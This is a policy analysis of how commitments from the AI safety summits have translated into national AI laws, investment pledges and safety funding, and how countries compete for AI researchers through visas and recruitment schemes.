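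### The British bill that has not arrived

The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill in preparation on the public safety risks of frontier AI. But Ritchie and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the government had yet to deliver, and it has still not introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

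Parliamentary committees have asked for legislation under governments of both main parties. Before the 2024 election, the House of Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was also worried that the institute was struggling to get the access companies had promised at Bletchley. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* repeated the complaint about access and identified ten gaps in British law. There is no legal power to examine a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release.

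Burnham's government has sent mixed signals about turning summit aims into law. In October its AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In the same speech, Narayan argued that laws need expert institutions behind them, noting that early factory laws achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. But Britain hasn't given its expert AI institutions a law to enforce.

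The government has instead offered an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting hospitals, energy and water. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how to cover the risk of losing control of AI, and how companies might report near misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn from AI-related security incidents, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The amendment's effect will depend on the later regulations, so it is too early to count it as a frontier AI law.

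On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. The most important promise companies made at Bletchley therefore looks likely to remain voluntary in Britain.

### France, South Korea and India

France leaves most AI regulation to the EU, whose AI Act applies directly in every member state. The French government helped shape the Act. In November 2023, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of the most general models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act has binding duties as well as a code, so the three governments got only part of what they wanted. The declaration never called for binding rules, so France did not break a promise by opposing them.

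South Korea is the only summit host with its own national law covering frontier models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. The government set the size threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, with further conditions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and officials announced a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

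The case for crediting a summit with Korea's AI law is stronger than most, but still mixed. A National Assembly committee had approved an earlier version in February 2023, before anyone had announced an AI summit, and the final law merged 19 bills. However, the act provides a legal basis for Korea's AI safety institute, which the government announced at the time of the Seoul summit. The summit may well explain that clause, though Korea would probably have had an AI law without the summit.

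India's government chose not to write a new law. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, rely mainly on existing legislation and voluntary measures, and propose a coordinating group of officials supported by experts and the safety institute. The government had consulted on a draft in January 2025, so the New Delhi summit at most set a deadline for finishing them. India did make narrower binding rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit, and require online platforms to label AI-generated content. Those rules respond to deepfakes, which were already a political problem in India.

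### China's plans for faster legislation

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the first summit. Companies offering generative AI services to the public must follow requirements on content, training data and security, and many must file their models with the authorities before launch. The rules were designed largely to control what the public sees, so they overlap only partly with the Bletchley agenda.

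A general AI law has taken longer. China's State Council put one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards are closer to what the summits discussed because they could cover training and testing as well as the finished product. For now, the announcement is a statement of intent. The earlier plans show that the idea of a general AI law predates Bletchley and that an announcement in Beijing may not lead to a law for years.

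### Summit aims and legal rules compared

| Summit aim | Legal rule | Force | Date | Link to the summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt a safety framework (Seoul) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Proposed in 2021; repeats a phrase from Bletchley |
| Companies publish and follow a framework (Seoul) | California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Indirect, through the companies' frameworks |
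| Companies publish and follow a framework (Seoul) | New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Modelled on California's law |
| Developers assess and reduce severe risks (Seoul) | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Fines up to 30 million won after a grace period | 22 January 2026 | Earlier bills predate the summits; the institute's legal basis came after Seoul |
| Developers share safety tests with governments (Bletchley) | US executive order | Revoked | October 2023 to January 2025 | Signed two days before Bletchley |
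| Governments test models before release (Bletchley) | No British law | Voluntary | – | – |
| Governments agree thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | None | – | – | – |
| Industry-led voluntary measures (New Delhi) | India's AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary | November 2025 | Drafted before the summit |

Legislators have mostly enacted duties that companies had already accepted or begun to carry out. They have been much slower to take decisions away from companies, such as how much risk is acceptable or whether a model may go on sale. The EU has gone furthest, since it can order a model off the market, but companies there still write the first draft of the criteria.

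### Would binding rules weaken a country's position?

Reynolds argued against a British law on competitive grounds. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese and can do without Britain. If they kept their newest models away, British businesses would fall behind, and the risks would remain because the models would still exist elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also relays a Guardian report that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, so a law on testing might reduce the amount of testing in Britain.

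Companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could handle images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its complaint was mainly about data protection. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so it would be easier to leave.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience gives this some support, since most of the leading developers signed its Code rather than leave. The voluntary access that Reynolds weighs against the risk of a law was also already in doubt. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain access" to models before release.

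Byrne's committee also argues that regulation would help Britain compete, because people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in additional output each year. But these are estimates of the benefit of AI, not of regulating it. Reynolds could use the same numbers to show what Britain would lose if companies withheld their models. The committee would have a stronger case if it could show that businesses adopted AI faster after a country passed safety rules.

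A British duty to publish a framework or report serious incidents would add little work for companies that already do this for the EU or California, and would give them little reason to leave. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, while several industry groups opposed it. A developer that already publishes a framework gains when its rivals have to do so too. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against compulsory testing or a power to stop a release, because these could delay a company by weeks in a close race.

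Governments can reduce the competitive disadvantage of regulating AI by adopting the same rules. Hochul brought New York's law close to California's, which spared companies from satisfying two very different sets of duties. To do this, she weakened her own state's bill, including by removing its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

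## Money announced at the summits and money spent

Since the Paris summit, leaders have used these meetings to announce hundreds of billions in data centre investment. The summit declarations don't include any of this money as a commitment. By early December 2026, companies had found land for most of the main French projects, but the EU hadn't awarded any contracts for its gigafactories, and the largest Indian pledges ran well into the 2030s.

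### From a headline to a working data centre

Suppose a president announces €10 billion for AI at a summit. The total consists of €6 billion that a foreign fund may invest in a data centre over ten years, a €2 billion loan from a public bank, €1.5 billion that the government first announced last year, and €500 million in new grants. Only the grants are new public spending. The borrower has to repay the loan, and if the loan is for the same data centre, the total counts part of the building's cost twice, once in the fund's €6 billion and once in the loan.

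An announcement does not commit anyone to spend money. The first binding step is a signed contract, perhaps for the land and a first phase worth €1 billion. Parliament must also approve any public money in a budget, usually before officials can sign anything. The developer then pays the builders and chip suppliers over several years. A finished building cannot operate until the grid operator connects it, so a project can spend most of its money and still offer no computing time.

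Governments also hold back part of the money they announce. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, is setting up two AI labs with "up to £60 million". It gave each lab about £8 million to start with, so only about £16 million was firm at launch. The rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

| Announcement | Headline sum | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French data centres, Paris summit | €109 billion | Nine of the 12 main projects had sites by January |
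| InvestAI, Paris summit | €200 billion | Mostly private plans; gigafactories not yet contracted |
| EU gigafactories, part of InvestAI | About €30 billion | Bidding stage, with awards due in 2027 |
| Current AI, Paris summit | $400 million | Foundation set up; the sum is what donors committed |
| Indian investments, New Delhi summit | Over $200 billion | Company pledges, the largest running to 2033 and 2035 |
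| British AI package, October 2026 | About £600 million | Announced for the Budget; new biosecurity lab still being set up |

### France's €109 billion

Most of the €109 billion French total belongs to private companies and foreign funds, although RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes it as money that France "committed". The AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told a parliamentary committee that France had put €2.5 billion of public money into its national AI strategy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026). The committee's chairman counted that sum from 2018. A report by the French Sénat puts the strategy's cost at €2.4 billion. Either figure is just over 2% of the €109 billion.

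The largest French project shows how imprecise the headline total is. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for a watchdog critical of the data centre boom, reports that MGX, an Emirati state fund, plans to invest between €30 billion and €50 billion in a data centre at Fouju, near Paris. The €20 billion gap between those figures is nearly a fifth of the national total. One of MGX's partners is Bpifrance, a public bank, so the "private" total may include some public money. The site is supposed to reach 1.4 gigawatts, almost 12 times the 120-megawatt capacity of France's largest data centre, which opened in 2025.

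There has been progress on the early steps. Lahaye cites a report in the newspaper La Tribune that the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion within ten months. In January 2026 Le Hénanff said that 75% of the 12 main projects had secured their sites. But a developer with a site may still lack a permit, a grid connection or enough customers, and neither figure measures spending.

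The French government has done more on what it controls directly. After the summit it identified 63 sites for data centres, and it cut their electricity tax again in the 2026 budget. In April 2026 parliament passed a law that lets developers bypass some environmental and planning rules. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the tax break dates from 2018. A former member of an environmental commission told Lahaye that a typical project had already grown from about 80 megawatts in 2020 to 250 in 2025.

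A second round of announcements in June 2026 made the French total harder to follow. Companies pledged €93 billion for 71 projects at Choose France, the government's annual investment event. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, accounted for up to €75 billion of this, including a first phase of about €45 billion. Only the first phase is a firm contractual commitment, according to *Choose France 2026* (Nachez). The rest of the €93 billion is a mixture of conditional maximums and plans spread over many years.

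In *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, Chang (2026) gives a figure for AI that is higher than the €93 billion for all projects at the same event. The higher figure may include older pledges. Chang also reports that officials and investors warned that grid limits and slow approvals could delay the work.

In November Macron set a new goal of one gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2028. He put the cost at about €50 billion over five years (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). SoftBank's first phase would provide 3.1 gigawatts for €45 billion, or about €14.5 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation for the gap is that SoftBank's figure leaves out most of the chips and Macron's includes them. If so, the two figures cover different things, and it makes little sense to add them together.

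### InvestAI and the seven gigafactories

The EU's €200 billion is also mostly private money. According to RUSI, European companies launched a €150 billion initiative at the Paris summit, and Ursula von der Leyen announced €58 billion for InvestAI and the AI factories combined. Together these come to €208 billion, and the extra €8 billion is probably for the AI factories. About three-quarters of the €200 billion depends on what companies decide to invest.

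Outsiders can follow the gigafactories more easily than any other part of InvestAI, because the EU has to run a public tender for them. It opened bidding for up to seven on 30 July 2026. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the computing power of the EU's largest existing data centre.

News reports gave very different sums for the same tender:

- Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, has €5 billion in the headline, which is probably the EU's own share. Eighteen member states are taking part too.
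- Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives €10 billion, the most that the EU and national governments together would pay.
- EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) adds at least €20 billion that the EU hopes to attract from private investors.
- Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also uses €30 billion but notes that only about €1 billion was committed.

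All four may be right, since they describe different steps. The committed money was about 3% of the largest headline figure and 0.5% of the €200 billion that von der Leyen had announced in Paris 17 months earlier.

Companies originally had until 12 November to bid. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had received no offers and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of offers three weeks before the original deadline proves little, because companies often submit large bids at the last minute. But the extension suggests that officials may not have been confident of getting good bids by November.

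The schedule is tight even without further delays. The EU planned to choose the winners by early 2027 and wanted each site running within 18 months of the contract signing. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. A winner that signed in March 2027 and took the full 18 months would open in September 2028, so meeting the target would mean building at least some sites faster than the contracts require.

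### Current AI

Current AI is the foundation behind the platform for public-interest AI that countries launched in Paris. Governments, charities and companies committed an initial $400 million, and the founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The foundation supports projects that private investors tend to neglect, such as open datasets and tools for languages with few speakers online.

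The $400 million should be easier to deliver than a data centre, because a foundation can make grants without a building permit or a power line. The founders have kept their promise to set up the foundation. But the initial $400 million is what donors said they would give, perhaps over several years. The cash they have paid in and the grants the foundation has paid out could both be much lower, and the foundation's accounts are the place to check both figures.

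### More than $200 billion in New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists the largest pledges. Reliance Industries and its telecoms company, Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035.

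Those two pledges add up to $210 billion, close to the minister's total, but they extend beyond his two-year period. If both companies spread their spending evenly and Adani took nine years, Reliance would spend about $31 billion in the first two years and Adani about $22 billion. The combined $53 billion is roughly a quarter of what Vaishnaw expected. Other investors may make up some of the difference, or the companies may spend faster at the start. Vaishnaw may also have counted the pledges in full, regardless of their dates.

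Some of the other money had been promised before the summit. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across developing countries by 2030, building on $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before. Only part of the $50 billion is for India. In a smaller but more definite deal, the American investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million purchase of shares in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI.

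By late 2026, less than a year had passed since the pledges. Most of the money from Reliance and Adani would still be unspent even if both companies were exactly on schedule, so it would be unfair to call the pledges broken. A fair first check would come in February 2028, at the end of the minister's two-year period.

### The British package of October 2026

Governments have also announced money for safety, but much less. On 24 October 2026 the British government published a package that included four security programmes totalling £415 million. Biosecurity gets £165 million and the AI Security Institute £120 million. HM Treasury divides the remaining £130 million, for cyber defence, between a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems (£70 million) and a "National Cyber Shield" (£60 million).

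EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts another £206 million for other purposes, such as investing in British AI companies and training chip designers. The full list comes to £621 million, a total the government didn't publish. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) calls the whole package security funding, although a third of the money is for other purposes.

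The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's total funding at "up to £300mn" by including up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of this support is credit for using the companies' models or computing power. Credits are useful to a lab that needs a lot of computing, but they can't pay salaries. They also cost the companies less than their face value, which is based on the selling price.

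Of the £415 million, only the institute's £120 million is clearly for studying the risks of AI models themselves. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines, which would help against a natural pandemic as well as an AI-assisted attack. The two cyber programmes also use AI as a defensive tool.

Grants to outside researchers are smaller still. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the British government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the institute later opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’* reports an initial £8 million for a laboratory on AI and cyber security, which the government announced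 at a NATO conference rather than an AI summit.

### Safety money and leadership money in Britain

Britain is a good country for comparing spending on AI safety with spending on AI leadership because it publishes figures for both over roughly the same years, 2026 to 2030. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as each, so the table uses a narrow and a broad definition of both.

Under the narrow definition, safety funding is £360 million, made up of the £240 million that the AI Security Institute received in the 2025 spending review and the new £120 million. The broad definition adds the October money for biosecurity and cyber defence, for a total of £655 million. Leadership funding, narrowly defined, is the £1.6 billion for the research strategy that DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs* describes as a plan to strengthen British leadership in AI over four years. The broad definition adds the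 government's £2 billion for compute, for a total of £3.6 billion.

| Leadership money for each £1 of safety money | Narrow safety (£360 million) | Broad safety (£655 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow leadership (£1.6 billion) | £4.40 | £2.40 |
| Broad leadership (£3.6 billion) | £10.00 | £5.50 |

All of these figures are sums the government has announced, not actual spending. The table leaves out private investment, the companies' credits, military spending, the earlier research grants and the £206 million in the October package that isn't for security. The government hasn't given an end date for much of the October money, so the table is based on the assumption that it falls within the same four years. Some of the £1.6 billion may pay for safety research, which would make the true ratios lower, and some may overlap with the £2 billion for compute.

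Britain plans to spend between four and ten times as much on AI leadership as on safety if safety is defined narrowly, and less than two and a half times as much if it is defined broadly. Both comparisons are accurate, but the narrow definition seems better for judging follow-through on Bletchley and Seoul, because those summits were about testing and controlling AI models.

### Why the ratio can mislead

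Safety research needs far less money than data centres do, so a low share of spending doesn't prove neglect. At Macron's price of €50 billion per gigawatt, the £5 million in the Challenge Fund would buy about a tenth of a megawatt of data centre capacity, enough to run fewer than a hundred advanced chips. The same money pays for at least 25 research projects. A country could also double its safety budget and still not find enough qualified people to hire.

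The objection has limits. Some safety work needs a lot of computing, such as experiments that train large models in different ways to see which behave badly. More data centres also mean more models to test. If a government doubled its leadership money every few years and left its safety money unchanged, the falling ratio of safety to leadership money would be a useful warning, even though the ratio in any one year means little.

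A better measure would compare funding with the cost of the work that needs doing. Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and testing each one properly costs £3 million. An institute that tests six has covered 60% of the models and needs another £12 million to test the other four, which is far less than a data centre costs. Governments could publish similar figures for research, such as how many good grant applications they turned down for lack of money.

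This measure would also show when money isn't the problem. If the institute missed those four models because their developers refused to hand them over, the extra £12 million would not help. If reports that Anthropic withheld a model are right, Britain may already face this problem with at least one developer.

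## How countries compete for AI researchers

Few people can do frontier AI research, and companies, universities and ministries in many countries want to hire the same ones. A government can therefore pay for a data centre or a testing institute and still not find the people to run it. At the Bletchley summit, governments agreed to build up their own expertise, but no summit declaration limits how aggressively countries may recruit each other's researchers.

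### Training, attracting and retaining

A country can train researchers, attract them from abroad or retain the ones it already has. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, recommend that America do all three.

Training researchers is the slowest way for a country to gain them. A student who starts university this year will probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2030s, and may then emigrate. A visa, a good salary or a relocation grant can bring in an experienced researcher within months. Whether researchers stay depends on pay, research grants, access to compute, and whether foreigners can settle permanently. A professor who can't get enough chips for an experiment may join a company that has them, so public computing schemes are partly a way to keep people in universities.

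Return programmes target emigrants, who already know the language and often have family at home. China started its best-known one, the Thousand Talents scheme, in 2008, according to *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026). The same paper cites research finding that emigration can benefit both the country researchers leave and the one they move to, because researchers abroad share ideas with colleagues at home.

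### The American visa fee

American technology companies rely heavily on the H-1B, a visa that lets an employer hire a skilled foreigner for up to six years. The government caps these visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they hire from abroad. In June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, voided the fee, ruling for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to revive it in July (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). In September Trump extended the order anyway, until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).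 A judge in California has since thrown out the policies for collecting the fee because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

The administration is also proposing a separate fee through ordinary rulemaking. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, calculates that some employers would owe over $214,000 per worker if both fees took effect. Employers planning to hire in 2027 can't know whether a visa will cost a few thousand dollars or more than $200,000, and that uncertainty may deter hiring even if the courts keep blocking the first fee.

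The economist George Borjas thinks employers would mostly pay a fee for H-1B visas. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) finds that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans. If an H-1B worker earns $120,000 a year, a comparable American would cost about $143,000, so the employer saves roughly $137,000 over six years. In Borjas's simulations, a fee between $118,000 and $264,000 would raise the most revenue and have little or no effect on the number of H-1B workers.

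Early on, however, petitions for workers subject to the fee fell, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump's Other Tariff*. It also cites a Bloomberg report that staffing firms were turning to foreign graduates already in America, for whom no fee was due. This suggests that the fee works mainly as a barrier to people still abroad. The drop in petitions doesn't refute Borjas, since employers could fill the same number of visas with different people.

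In AI, the fee would do more to stop universities from bringing in young researchers than to stop large companies from hiring established ones. It is about 3% of six years' salary for a researcher earning $500,000 a year at a frontier company, but well over a year's pay for a postdoctoral researcher earning $70,000 at a university.

The government also changed the lottery for capped visas to give better odds to jobs with higher wage levels. These levels are relative to the occupation and local area, so a new AI graduate in San Francisco can earn a high salary and still be at a low level. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery on the H-1B Visa* (2026) estimates that the lottery and the fee together would raise the average pay of those selected by 6.7% to 16.7%, mostly because of the lottery. India's share of the selected workers would fall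 from 66.8% to between 55.7% and about 63%.

### What other governments offer

Other countries have tried to recruit the people America deters. China's K visa, available since October 2025, lets young foreign graduates in science and technology apply without a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese employer. An H-1B applicant needs an employer and usually has to be selected in a lottery. But the Chinese government was vague at first about who would qualify for the K visa, and few foreign researchers speak Chinese. China's money may matter more than its visa. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, summarising a New York Times article, mentions competitive salaries, research funding and relocation packages. China also puts pressure on researchers to stay. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid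 travelling to the United States.

Britain set up a Global Talent Taskforce in June 2025 to court researchers and entrepreneurs directly, with a £54 million fund to help universities recruit researchers. The government expected the fund to cover 60 to 80 people over five years, including members of the researchers' teams. That is a generous £675,000 to £900,000 each, but 80 people is few across all the sciences. A five-year visa for exceptional researchers cost about £6,000 in 2025, mostly for a health charge paid upfront, plus a similar amount for each family member.

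The EU's larger programme, Choose Europe, provides €500 million for 2025 to 2027 and offers some researchers seven-year grants. It too covers every field of science. The long grants suit academics who fear political interference in their funding, but are less suited to AI researchers who mainly want chips and a company salary.

Canada has been the quickest to respond to American visa policy. In 2023 it offered open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders and received enough applications to fill them within two days. In its November 2025 budget, it promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Recruits may not stay, however, because American companies can hire them away from Toronto as easily as from anywhere else.

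India concentrates on training. Its AI mission plans fellowships for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. A separate scheme pays scientists of Indian origin to spend up to two months a year at an Indian institution. Short visits are a realistic aim for a country that can't match American salaries. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country.

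### From the MacroPolo tracker to the newest counts

The Global AI Talent Tracker, from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, is the best-known record of where AI researchers go. MacroPolo looked up where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American.

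The first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for 2022. The Economist produced figures for 2025, which City AM reported in *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |
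| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | – |
| Chinese graduates who were in China | 37% | – | Nearly 70% |

Chinese-trained researchers in America made up about the same share of NeurIPS authors in 2022 as in 2019, so the sharp fall in the American share doesn't mean that they left. In 2019, people with Chinese first degrees made up 27% of authors at American institutions. By 2022 they made up 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying by the American share of all authors gives about 16% in both years (0.27 × 0.59 and 0.38 × 0.42). NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022, so the number of these researchers probably grew.

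China's pool had grown much faster. About 55% of Chinese-trained authors were in America in 2019 and about 34% in 2022, calculated by dividing that 16% by the Chinese-trained share of all authors. Most of the additional researchers stayed in China.

Researchers from other countries also moved less. MacroPolo found that 42% of the authors in its 2022 sample worked outside their home country, down from 55% in 2019. Nearly all the Indian authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed in India.

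### How the choice of sample changes the picture

These results depend on which conference the researchers choose and which authors they count as "top". For example, two conferences might have 1,000 authors each, and Conference A might pick 100 of its authors to give talks.

| Authors counted | Working in the US | Working in China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference A, all 1,000 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
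| Conference A, the 100 giving talks | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Conference B, all 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Both conferences, all 2,000 | 35% | 44% | 21% |

The United States can appear narrowly ahead, far ahead or well behind, depending on which AI researchers are counted. If an analyst counted only the speakers at Conference A one year and all its authors the next, China's share would appear to rise by 13 percentage points even if no researcher had moved.

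Real studies differ in the same way. MacroPolo's main figures cover roughly the top 20% of researchers, but America's lead is much larger in its figures for the top 2%. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, while the previous year's assessment focused on papers chosen for special presentation. It also counts affiliations, so a professor who works part-time for Google appears twice. Its finding that research is concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco is useful, but we shouldn't read it as a change from the year before.

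China's rise extends beyond NeurIPS. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the student publication The Stanford Review, reports that American papers at ICLR, another leading conference, outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, and that the two were almost level in 2025.

Conference data also miss people who don't publish, including a growing share of the staff at frontier companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 but only six in 2024, although companies produced a growing share of notable models. Author counts therefore probably understate the talent in American companies, and perhaps in Chinese companies that have become more secretive.

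### How many Chinese researchers stay in America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 people from the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. A Georgetown University study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in America up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. The follow-up result is close to that rate, given its margin of error of about seven percentage points.

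The result is surprising because the intervening period included threats to ban Chinese students, pandemic travel restrictions and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese researchers at American universities felt that the government had racially profiled them. But a retention rate counts every researcher equally, and the ten who went to China were unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

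In a 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the backgrounds of the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, which Johnston and Zegart present as evidence that America has a problem retaining researchers.

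The figure of 70.3% can't support that conclusion. A sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people who work in China, just as a survey of Google's staff in California would find mostly people who had stayed in America. To measure retention, one has to start with everyone who was in America and see who left, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The 53.5% figure is more informative because it shows that a Chinese company can build a frontier model with a mostly home-grown team, and American visa policy has little influence over people who never apply for a visa.

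The China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website, lists 164 people who graduated in 2015 and 1,480 who graduated in 2025. Many of the recent graduates haven't yet had to decide between staying abroad and going home, so the overall return rate is weak evidence of what they will eventually do.

### The fall in movement to the United States

Stanford HAI uses a different kind of data, from the company Zeki, which identifies people by the papers, datasets and models they produced. The data include about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which ranks second. They exclude talent in China, so they don't show how many people return there.

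America's net inflow of AI researchers (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures appear to be monthly averages, which would put the 2025 total at about 310 people. Britain had a net inflow of about five a month, while Canada had a net loss of seven and India a net loss of 17. Canada lost researchers despite trying to attract H-1B holders, though its latest recruitment money came too late to affect most of 2025.

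On Stanford HAI's website, *Research and Development* describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers "moving to the United States", but the accompanying chart shows net flows, or arrivals minus departures. If 500 people arrive each month and 200 leave, the net inflow is 300. If departures rise to 474 and arrivals stay the same, it drops to 26, a fall of more than 90%. The United States is clearly gaining fewer researchers and developers on balance, but the figures don't show whether fewer are coming or more are leaving. These problems need different policies, since cheaper visas would help with the first and better research funding or permanent residence with the second.

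### What companies do when they can't get visas

Data on flows can't show the effects of a visa restriction, because companies that want many foreign workers differ from other companies in many ways. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) addressed this problem by using two events that companies didn't control.

In 2004 the cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon measured how much each American multinational had depended on the visas in 2001, when there were enough for everyone, and compared how the companies' foreign workforces grew before and after the cut. Before it, foreign employment had followed similar trends at heavy users of the visas and at companies that had not applied for any H-1B workers. Afterwards, the heavy users increased employment at their existing foreign subsidiaries by 27% more than the companies that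 had not applied.

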